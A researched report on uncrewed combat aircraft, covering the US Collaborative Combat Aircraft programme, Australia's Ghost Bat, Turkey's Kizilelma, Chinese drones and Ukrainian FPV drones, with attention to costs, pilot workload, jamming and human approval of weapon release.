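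Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave Congress the 2024 figures. The April 2026 figure comes from a budget presentation described in Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*, and the June figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, announced the latest goal, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Rogoway reports that all 500 aircraft would come from the program's first phase, which the Air Force calls Increment 1.

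The Air Force intends to have about 1,000 CCAs eventually. This total is different from Meink's goal for 2032, which is 1,000 new autonomous aircraft of all kinds, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*. Half of those would be successors to the MQ-9 Reaper, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

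The new goal is much harder to meet than the old one. If the Air Force has about 150 aircraft at the end of the decade, it will need another 350 in two or three years, or about 120 to 175 a year. Its 2027 budget request includes nearly $1 billion for production. At $30 million each, that would buy about 33 aircraft, even with nothing spent on spare parts or support equipment. General Atomics has since brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help raise output, according to *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026).

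Deliveries have begun, at least for trials. Singsit (2026) reports in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* that the Air Force received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in September 2026. The first operational aircraft are due towards the end of the decade. Allen and Goldston don't expect a meaningful number of them until September 2029, and worry that this would be too late if China invaded Taiwan before then.

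### Software sold separately

Two layers of software fly a CCA. Flight-control software, including the autopilot, keeps the aircraft in the air and on course. Mission autonomy software turns an order, such as an instruction to patrol an area, into a series of manoeuvres. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft so it can replace either without replacing the other.

For this to work, any company's software has to fit any company's aircraft, so the Air Force owns a common set of technical rules, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, that every supplier must follow. Early in 2026 the Air Force put software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI, a company that specialises in autonomous flight, on the YFQ-44A. The suppliers also showed that one company's software could hand over an aircraft to another's in flight, according to Forecast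 International. This is good evidence that the connection between software and aircraft works, but weaker evidence that the software will perform equally well on both aircraft in combat, because their sensors and handling differ.

Six companies can sell mission software to the programme over the next six years: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won production options and are competing to supply the first aircraft. They have six months to improve their software, until mid-December 2026 if the period began with the June announcement. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months. By summer 2027 it will choose a main supplier, whose software must be good enough for the first operational unit by then.

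The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, judging partly by their feedback. This gives suppliers a reason to keep improving it after winning a contract. But the feedback will come from exercises until there is a war, and pilots might prefer software that behaves predictably in an exercise to software that would cope better with an enemy.

Anduril is the only company with contracts for both the aircraft and the software. If it wins in 2027, General Atomics aircraft will fly with a rival's software, and the Air Force will find out how well its common rules protect it from depending on one supplier.

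### What the pilot directs

The Air Force wants CCAs to fly themselves with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany. The clearest public account of that direction comes from trials in which General Atomics used the MQ-20 Avenger as a stand-in for a CCA. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 from the cockpit with a tablet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*. In a later flight the F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to carry out tactical manoeuvres, change its route, fly a combat air patrol and engage simulated threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

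Orders like these leave most of the flying to software. A pilot who orders a patrol doesn't have to handle the throttle or work out each turn. (In separate tests, software has flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights.)

An F-22 pilot first controlled an actual CCA, an FQ-44, in October 2026. F-22s will be the first aircraft to direct CCAs in service, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave high-level directives. Both CCA designs, the FQ-42A and the FQ-44, had flown alongside crewed fighters by September, but flying in formation is a much easier test than fighting as a team. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describes teaming trials as still to come.

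The controller may also be on the ground. In August 2026 the U.S. Air Force brought five companies to Springfield, Ohio, to test portable control stations in conditions like those of a wartime deployment, according to its list of milestones.

It is unclear how many aircraft one pilot can supervise. Kendall's 2023 plan for 1,000 CCAs initially assumed two for each of 500 fighters, but that figure was for budget planning and didn't come from a trial. In each of the F-22 flights, one pilot directed only one aircraft. In a 2024 Lockheed Martin experiment, a person aboard an L-39 training jet used a touchscreen to direct two jets under software control against mock enemies. However, that person's job was to manage the battle, whereas a pilot alone in an F-22 also has to fly and fight.

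In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate the limit for robots in general, which they called fan-out:

**number of robots = (time a robot can work unattended ÷ time it takes to instruct it) + 1**

In an invented example, if a pilot needs 10 seconds to give an aircraft an order and it can then manage alone for 50 seconds, the pilot could handle six aircraft. If the fight becomes confusing, so that each order takes 20 seconds and the aircraft can manage alone for only 20 seconds afterwards, the number falls to two. Both numbers are upper limits, because the formula leaves no time for the pilot's own aircraft.

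Better software raises the limit by letting each aircraft work alone for longer. Approving weapon release is harder to speed up. If the pilot has to approve every shot, several aircraft may need a decision in the same few seconds, probably while the pilot is also under attack. The pilot would then have to delay some shots or approve them with little thought, unless they had given broader permission in advance.

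The evidence on workload is therefore limited. The trials show that a fighter pilot can direct an uncrewed jet in flight and that tablets are good enough for experiments, but not how directing two or more aircraft in a fight affects the pilot's own flying and judgment. Rogoway lists control from the cockpit among the problems the programme is still working on.

### The April 2026 crash

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in California. Defense One attributes the crash to an error in the autopilot program. General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks and resumed in May with corrected software.

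The error was in the software that flies the aircraft, which is separate from the mission software that three companies are competing to supply, so the crash is no evidence about the quality of their work. It does show a risk of replacing pilots with software, which is that every aircraft running the same program has the same error, while a pilot's mistake usually affects only one aircraft. But a correction can also go to the whole fleet at once, whereas an air force has to retrain pilots one by one.

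Having two designs limited the damage to the programme. Air Force personnel completed an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California that month, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. If the Air Force later installs one supplier's mission software on both aircraft, it will lose some of this protection.

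Helfrich said the crash played no part in the decision to buy from both companies. The decision came about two months after the crash, ahead of schedule. With a pilot aboard, the same failure could have killed someone, and an early production order would have been much harder to defend.

### The July 2026 firing

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a live missile. An Anduril executive described the sequence, which Trevithick quotes in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026):

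1. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base.
2. Anduril's software, Lattice, received data on the position and movement of a target.
3. A human operator ordered the aircraft to engage it.
4. The aircraft fired an AIM-120.

The aircraft fired a real missile at a simulated target, so the test could show whether it could carry out an order and release the missile safely, but not whether the missile would hit. Turkish and Australian uncrewed jets had already shot down target drones in December 2025. The operator was probably not in a fighter, because an F-22 pilot first controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit three months after this test.

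The U.S. Air Force stated in its release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It added that the decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator, who keeps control of the aircraft at all times. In the same release, General White said that CCAs could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

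Both statements can be true. UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* explains that a human sets the limits and authorises the attack, and the aircraft carries out some of the steps that follow automatically. In July the operator ordered an attack on one particular target, so a human was in the loop.

How much human judgment remains depends on how broad the "parameters" can be. An order to fire at one identified aircraft leaves the software to decide little more than timing and technique. Permission to fire at any aircraft that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes would let the software choose the target, even though a pilot had defined the area and the time. The Air Force's promise that the decision belongs "exclusively" to a human seems to rule out the second kind of order, but neither the release nor the trial shows how broad an order can be. Directive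 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is relevant to this question.

The promise of control at all times also depends on the radio link. If an enemy jams the link, an aircraft that needs permission for each shot can only hold its fire or act on permission it already has. Flying in the secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert was not a demanding test of control under jamming.

The FQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November 2026, also at a digital target, over the Navy's range at China Lake, California. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that it was the first CCA to fire from an internal bay. The bay complicates the release because the missile has to clear the aircraft before it flies away. The test added little to what was already known about human control.

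### Would a commander risk one?

Both aircraft have wheels and return to a runway, so neither is strictly expendable. The practical question is whether a commander would treat them as attritable.

The best reason to think so is that a commander would be choosing between a CCA and a crewed fighter. An F-35A costs about three times as much, and it carries a pilot who was expensive to train and may need rescuing. A commander who had to send one of them first into an area full of missiles would readily choose the CCA. The Air Force also doesn't plan to keep CCAs for decades, so losing one means losing fewer years of service than losing an F-35 would.

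Some war plans assume heavy use of this kind. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, Travis Sharp modelled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the mid-2030s in which the Air Force deploys 500 CCAs, according to Asia Times. That is as many as the service now hopes to own in 2032, and a commander who deployed them all would almost certainly expect to lose some.

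The first reason for doubt is the price, which gives commanders good reason for the caution that Schwartz and colleagues predicted in 1997. A commander with few aircraft and slow replacements has reason to hold on to them, even if they carry no crew. Suppose 150 CCAs each fly once a day and the enemy destroys 5 percent of them per sortie. The Air Force would lose seven or eight aircraft on the first day, worth up to $225 million, and half the fleet within two weeks. At a loss rate of 1 percent, it would lose half in ten weeks.

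The break-even loss rate against missiles is not much help here, because a cruise missile can't replace an aircraft whose main job is to fight other aircraft. What the CCA achieves before it is lost matters more. At $30 million, it may be cheap if it shoots down an enemy fighter or draws fire that would have hit an F-35, but it is expensive if it is lost while carrying two missiles that an F-35 could have fired from a safer distance.

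Commanders will probably take risks with CCAs that they would not take with pilots, but ration them while there are only 150. A larger fleet and faster production would probably make commanders more willing to lose them, perhaps more so than a modest price cut would. Peacetime behaviour is a poor guide to wartime decisions. General Atomics stopped flying for six weeks after losing one prototype because it had to find the fault first, but a wartime commander might accept the same risk and keep flying.

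The Air Force seems unsure that it has the price right. It first planned an expensive, stealthy aircraft for the second phase, Increment 2, but reconsidered after wargames suggested that large numbers of simpler aircraft would be more useful in the Pacific. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Meink was leaning towards a cheaper, less sophisticated aircraft. Nine companies are competing for Increment 2, but in June 2026 Helfrich had no new timetable to give.

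## Loyal wingmen in Australia, Turkey and China

Australia, Turkey and China have also built uncrewed jets to fly alongside fighters. Australia has published the most complete account of how one of these jets came to fire a missile.

### The Ghost Bat

Boeing's Australian subsidiary unveiled its Airpower Teaming System in 2019, and Australia ordered three prototypes, according to *Air Force's Ghost Bat combat drone program given official go-ahead* (McLaughlin, 2025). The aircraft, now called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, first flew in February 2021. It is 11.7 metres long, nearly twice the length of Anduril's Fury, and has a range of about 3,700 kilometres, according to *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* (Szondy, 2026).

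The Ghost Bat has no cockpit, so the air force can fit different sets of sensors in its nose. An armament technician told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the aircraft sits much lower than a Super Hornet fighter, so his team had to find a new way to lift a missile onto it. He added that there was no pilot to go through the checks with.

In December 2025 the Australian government announced A$1.4 billion (about US$977 million) to move the Ghost Bat from prototypes into production. Of this, A$754 million goes to a contract for seven aircraft and three years of development and support, according to Boeing (2025). That comes to about A$108 million per aircraft, but this is not a unit price because it includes the development and support.

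Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, wants each Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). This goal is the only public guide to the price. Measured against an F-35A at about US$90 million, it would be about US$9 million, less than a third of the upper estimate for an American CCA. This looks ambitious for an aircraft larger than Fury, and Conroy said that lowering the cost depended partly on orders from Australia and abroad.

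Conroy also wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one. Australia cancelled its fourth F-35A squadron in 2024 and has 72 of the fighters, according to The Strategist's *Future RAAF air combat capability (1)*. Three Ghost Bats for each F-35A would make 216. So far Australia has contracted for 18, including eight early test aircraft, according to *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). The Australian Department of Defence (2026) plans to invest up to A$41 billion in air operations and long-range strike, including the Ghost Bat.

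Boeing intends the last of the 18 aircraft, the first "Block 3", for combat. It will have wings about 25 percent larger, an internal bay for two AIM-120 missiles or four small bombs, and a data link that reaches beyond the horizon, so a controller will no longer have to stay nearby. AIN's *Full Speed Ahead for Boeing MQ-28 Collaborative Combat Ghost Bat* (2026) describes the design as attritable and reports that the first operational aircraft are due in 2028.

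### The December 2025 shot

On 8 December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Two crewed aircraft took part: an F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner that carries a large radar and a team of operators. Boeing (2025) describes the sequence:

1. The three aircraft took off from separate places, and an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat.
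2. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, and found and tracked the target.
3. The three aircraft shared the targeting data.
4. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position.
5. The E-7A operator authorised the attack.
6. The Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 and destroyed the target.

The Ghost Bat's software calculated the firing solution and released the missile, according to AIN. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but a human was in the loop, because a human approved the attack on that particular target.

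Making the decision aboard the E-7A eases the workload problem in the American plan, because its operator, unlike an F-22 pilot, can concentrate on the uncrewed aircraft. In June 2025 a single operator aboard an E-7A controlled two Ghost Bats at once, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). But the attack then depends on links between several aircraft, and the E-7A is a large and conspicuous target.

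The trial is weaker evidence that the Ghost Bat keeps aircrew out of danger, because a crewed Super Hornet had to find the target. If it used its radar, a real enemy could have detected it from the signals. Some Ghost Bats now carry an infrared sensor, which gives off no such signals, and might in future search for targets themselves.

A year later, in December 2026, Boeing announced that a Ghost Bat had dropped its first bomb, on a US Navy range in California. The aircraft flew itself to a release point while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator on the ground then authorised the attack.

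### Kızılelma

Baykar, the Turkish company best known for the TB2 armed drone, delivered its first three Kızılelma jets on 19 November 2026. They had passed their acceptance tests, and the type had flown 600 test and training sorties, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye'nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026). Baykar called the Kızılelma the first uncrewed fighter in any country's inventory. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a fighter, because China put its GJ-11 combat drone into service in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey's unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026).

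The Kızılelma first flew in December 2022 and can carry 1,500 kilograms of equipment and weapons. Its design favours high performance over stealth, according to TWZ's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025).

The test in that headline took place off Turkey's Black Sea coast about ten days before the Australian one, on 28 November according to The Aviationist (2025) or 29 November according to Janes. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) says that the Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked a jet-powered target, which the aircraft then hit with a Gökdoğan missile. Five crewed F-16s also took part. TWZ pointed out that the F-16s could have supplied the targeting data, and that it was unclear whether someone in an F-16 or on the ground was controlling the drone.

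Baykar is probably right about the radar, since Janes gives the same account, though Janes may have got it from the company. If so, the Kızılelma found its own target, which the Ghost Bat did not do in its test. Baykar's announcement leaves out who gave permission to attack the target, but a celebratory press release could easily omit this even if an officer approved the shot in the usual way.

The 2025 shots, which both companies advertised as world firsts, were new in using longer-range, radar-guided missiles. Drones had fired at aircraft before. In 2002 an American Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, which then shot the drone down, and in 2017 a Reaper destroyed a target drone.

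Baykar designed the Kızılelma to fly from the Turkish navy's TCG Anadolu, according to *Kizilelma* (Σταύρου, 2026). The Anadolu is an amphibious assault ship with a short flat deck and no catapults, so aircraft must take off under their own power in a short run. Turkey had planned to use the F-35B, which can land vertically, until the United States removed it from the F-35 programme in 2019. Leaving out the crew makes an aircraft slightly lighter, and a failed landing would not kill a pilot. But Baykar was still developing the ship-capable version in November 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Erdogan* (2026), so the three aircraft it delivered do not show that the Kızılelma can operate from a ship.

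### What China has flown

China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. The best known was the GJ-11, a tailless flying wing with its air intake on top and its weapons inside. In November 2026 state media showed it making its first live-fire strike and flying with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026). A Chinese commentator estimated its take-off weight at over 10 tons (Global Times, *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability*, 2026).

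Two human operators "scored a first-round hit" in that strike, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). This is good evidence that people took part in the attack, but the phrase could mean anything from guiding the weapon to approving a shot that software had prepared.

Much less is known about the newer aircraft in the parade, which DefenseMirror's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China's V-Day Parade* (2025) sorts into "wingman" and "air superiority" types. According to The Aviationist's *China's New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025), nobody outside China had seen them fly by then. TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) describes one, a large uncrewed fighter, as either close to flying or "a very authentic mock-up". Analysts have inferred a good deal from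 photographs. For example, Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* suggests that a groove in the wings of one design might mean that they fold for use on aircraft carriers.

One of the parade drones reappeared at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, next to a stealth drone that China had not shown before. Chinese internet users guessed that the pair could be loyal wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft or training targets, according to *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026).

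The FH-97A has moved from display model to aircraft. Its maker, Feihong, showed a mock-up of the related FH-97 in 2021 and one of the FH-97A in 2022. The version at Zhuhai in 2026 looked quite different, and photographs show it taking off from a runway, according to *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026). NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, describes the FH-97A as a loyal wingman controlled remotely by crewed aircraft. It could carry missiles, act as a decoy, jam radar or release small drones against ground targets.

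Chinese and American commentators disagree about how many people this control requires. China has a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and Fu Qianshao, a former Chinese air force researcher, argues that a lone pilot would be too busy in combat to take on such extra tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* reports that US Air Force officials say tests show one F-22 pilot can comfortably direct up to six CCAs. Those tests were presumably in simulators, since F-22 pilots have so far directed only one aircraft at a time in flight.

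The state-owned manufacturer AVIC also brought models of a light fighter to Zhuhai, according to *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026). The fighter, which is only a concept, would have crewed and uncrewed versions. Building both on one production line might save money, but the uncrewed version would lose some of the design freedom that comes from having no cockpit.

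### The aircraft compared

| Aircraft | Weight or other measure of size | Price | Stage in late 2026 | Reusability | Stated human role in firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat (Australia) | 11.7 m long | Goal of a tenth of a crewed aircraft's | In testing; operational aircraft due in 2028 | Attritable | Operator authorised both weapon tests |
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Carries 1,500 kg | Not known | First three delivered | Reusable | Not stated for the 2025 missile test |
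| GJ-11 (China) | Over 10 tons at take-off (estimate) | Not known | In service | Reusable | Operators took part in first live strike |
| FH-97A (China) | Not known | Not known | Flight testing | Probably reusable, since it uses a runway | Control from crewed aircraft; approval of shots not stated |
| Large parade fighter (China) | Not known | Not known | On display in 2025; flight status unclear | Not known | Not known |

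### Do rival programmes push one another?

Competition could lead air forces to field these aircraft sooner, or to stop requiring a person to approve each shot. There is some evidence that it affects schedules, but almost none that it has loosened the requirement for human approval.

The two missile tests of late 2025 look like a race, at least for publicity. Boeing had announced in November that the Ghost Bat would fire a missile in December, and TWZ suggested that Turkey may have wanted to draw some of the attention away. The Kızılelma had first carried its missile in flight only ten days before firing it. Baykar earns about 90 percent of its revenue from exports, and Australia hopes to sell the Ghost Bat to its allies, so the two makers may have been competing for export sales more than for military advantage.

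Chinese designers evidently follow foreign work. Inside Unmanned Systems calls the FH-97 and FH-97A clear imitations of the Valkyrie and the Ghost Bat. Copying can speed up development, but the resemblance doesn't show that China sped up because of its rivals. According to *China accelerates air combat modernisation* (Kadidal, 2025), China is fast-tracking its air-combat programmes in line with its own modernisation goals for the coming decade.

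Turkey and Australia had other reasons too. Al-Monitor attributes the Kızılelma to Turkey's wish to depend less on foreign suppliers after Western sanctions and export restrictions. Australia had fewer F-35s than it once planned. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues for such aircraft partly because China can strike targets up to 5,500 kilometres from its mainland, but that reason concerns Chinese missiles rather than drones. The Turkish test also doesn't seem to have hurried Boeing, which carried out its own firing in the month it had already announced. Australia still doesn't expect an operational aircraft until 2028, seven years after the first flight.

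Concern about human approval predates all of these tests. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) describes a fear that armed drones make governments readier to use force, and a "wider worry" about letting the aircraft decide whether to kill. Competition could make the second problem worse, because if one side's aircraft can fire without human approval, the other side may fear that its own will be shot down while waiting for it.

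The strength of that pressure depends on how much a delay matters. If two aircraft approach each other at 600 metres a second and an operator takes five seconds to approve a shot, they get 3 kilometres closer in that time, about 5 percent of the Gökdoğan's reported range of 40 miles. That is a modest disadvantage for one long-range shot, but it would be much greater at close quarters.

An Anduril executive used the phrase "on the loop" to describe how the YFQ-44A flies a mission plan and lands. An opinion article in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, quotes the executive and presents operators as already moving "on the loop". But a human ordered the attack when the aircraft fired a missile in July 2026.

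The Ghost Bat is the best evidence so far against a relaxation of human control. An operator authorised both its shot in December 2025 and the bomb drop announced a year later. By then, the United States had fired missiles from both CCA designs and Turkey had received its first jets. A Boeing executive promoted the bomb test as "keeping humans firmly in control", so the company seems to think human approval helps sell the aircraft.

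Peacetime tests are a limited guide to wartime policy, though, because an air force has little to lose by waiting for approval on a test range. Hardware is no better a guide. An air force may strictly forbid autonomous attacks by an aircraft that can find and hit a target alone, and it might need only new software to let an aircraft that now requires permission attack without it. In a war, radio jamming would probably give an air force more reason to relax the requirement for human approval than a rival's programme does.

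## Ukraine's attack drones and the loss of the radio link

A CCA costs so much that a commander would hesitate to risk one. The drones that do much of the killing in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars, and most fly only once. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that its operator steers through a live video link. The most common kind flies into its target and explodes. One-way attack drones do the same at much longer range. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers.

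These attack drones are expendable, so no break-even loss rate applies to them. Their value depends on how many it takes to hit a target and on what happens when the operator loses the radio link, which happens every day in Ukraine.

### Production and price

FPV drones reached the battlefield in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. In January 2026 the security council put Ukraine's capacity at over 8 million a year. Actual output may be well below that, because the Australian researchers said production could double in 2026 only with international funding.

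Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV drone team in 2024 and 2025, estimates in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the materials for one sortie cost about $500. At that price, Ukraine's whole output of these drones for 2025 would cost about $2.25 billion, as much as 25 F-35As.

The drones are cheap partly because armies tolerate faults that nobody would accept in a crewed aircraft. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a defect that stopped them taking off, and the team stripped many of these for parts. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead failed to explode. This tolerance for faults goes far beyond what engineers had in mind in the 1990s when they proposed dropping the "man-rated" standard.

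Ukraine's security council attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones of all kinds carried out more than 95 percent of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Drones' share of strikes can exaggerate their contribution. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable bomb-dropping drone had already hit. Fewer than 10% did something no other weapon could have done. A mortar shell costs less than $100 and can land within five minutes of a request, whereas an FPV sortie took about 15 minutes in good conditions.

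### How often they hit

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, here one that its operator has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published the best-known estimates of its effect in the 2025 CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar estimates that drones hit about 10 to 20 percent of the time without it and 70 to 80 percent with it.

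These figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar reports that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. That is stronger evidence than one company's claim, but some of the people who agreed sell guidance systems, and nobody ran a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. The figures also count a drone as hitting its target if it reaches a "reasonable radius" around it. A guided drone will probably hit a tank, but perhaps not where the strike would destroy it.

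The size of the improvement depends on the operator's skill. Frontline operators told Bondar that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled operators manage 30 to 50 percent. Guidance would therefore roughly double a skilled crew's hit rate, while a novice's might rise fivefold.

Jajcay kept a tally for his own team, which flew without guidance. It hit the intended target on 43 percent of sorties. The figure falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions that the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or jamming, so the definition of a mission can change the rate by half. Applying Jajcay's $500 to each estimate, and adding the $50 to $100 that one Ukrainian company charges for a guidance module, gives the following:

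| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's team, no guidance | 43% | 2.3 | about $1,160 |
| Bondar, no guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 | $2,500–$5,000 |
| Bondar, with guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | about $690–$860 |

Jajcay's tally also allows a rough check of Bondar's higher figure. Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the team's sorties, Ukrainian jamming another 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent. That leaves 63 of every 100 sorties with a usable link, and 43 of those 63, or 68 percent, hit their targets. If terminal guidance had saved every drone that lost its link, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the team's overall hit rate would also have been 68 percent, just below Bondar's range. Assuming that guidance would save every drone is generous, because it helps only once the target is in the camera's view, and a jammer may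 break the link before then.

There seems to be no comparable hit rate for 2026. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) replies directly to Jajcay that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Axe points to larger "middle-strike" drones, which range about 150 miles behind the front and began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026. These strikes are good evidence that the technology works, but they don't show how many drones missed.

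### The crews are still in danger

There also seems to be no reliable public count of the drone operators either side has lost. Losing an FPV drone doesn't kill its crew, but they still have to work within range of the enemy. Jajcay's operators were often up to 10 kilometres from their drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a crew commander whose vehicle made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

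Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the "crew" of people behind each drone deserves more attention than the aircraft. One way to protect these people is to move them farther from the front. Defense One (2026) describes a Ukrainian vision in which operators work from Kyiv, Lviv or even foreign cities. That would make them much safer, but they would depend on longer communication links, which give an enemy more to disrupt.

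### What happens when the link fails

A jammer transmits powerful radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can no longer pick out its operator's commands or a satellite navigation signal. According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones to disrupt whole areas.

Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the radio signal, and a drone often loses contact as it descends towards its target. Jajcay's team sometimes dealt with this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it there. In effect, nobody was steering for the last few seconds, even before guidance software arrived.

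Terminal guidance is a more accurate version of the same thing. In the systems that CSIS describes, an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The operator flies the drone to the area and searches for a target through its camera.
2. The operator picks a target and locks the software onto it.
3. The software takes over the flying and follows the target if it moves.
4. If the link still works, the operator can adjust the point of impact. If it fails, the drone carries on.

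In typical combat conditions, the operator can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away, well outside the radius of a portable jammer, so the drone no longer needs instructions by the time it reaches the jamming. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack, in which the link to the drone was "spotty" but the lock held, and other drones then confirmed the hit.

A human is in the loop for this attack, but nobody can call it off once the link fails. If a drone locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 25 metres a second (an assumed speed), it takes 40 seconds to arrive. In that time a civilian car could pull up beside the target, or the software could start following the wrong vehicle. Forty seconds is much less than the several hours Flade gave for a cruise missile, but cruise missiles are usually fired at targets that can't move.

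Long-range drones need more autonomy. CSIS reports that they cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of jammers along the Russian border and follow routes of more than 1,000 points to avoid air defences. Their software works out their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. None of this involves choosing a target. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, said he received a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, prepared by people he never met.

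In CSIS's 2025 account, the Lyutyi flew parts of its route by itself, but a person steered the final approach. By June 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switched from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The two accounts may describe different drones, but they suggest that control of the final approach is also moving from a person to the drone itself.

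### Software that finds its own targets

In terminal guidance, the drone follows an object that a person has picked. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Both could use the same camera and much of the same software, so the distinction depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

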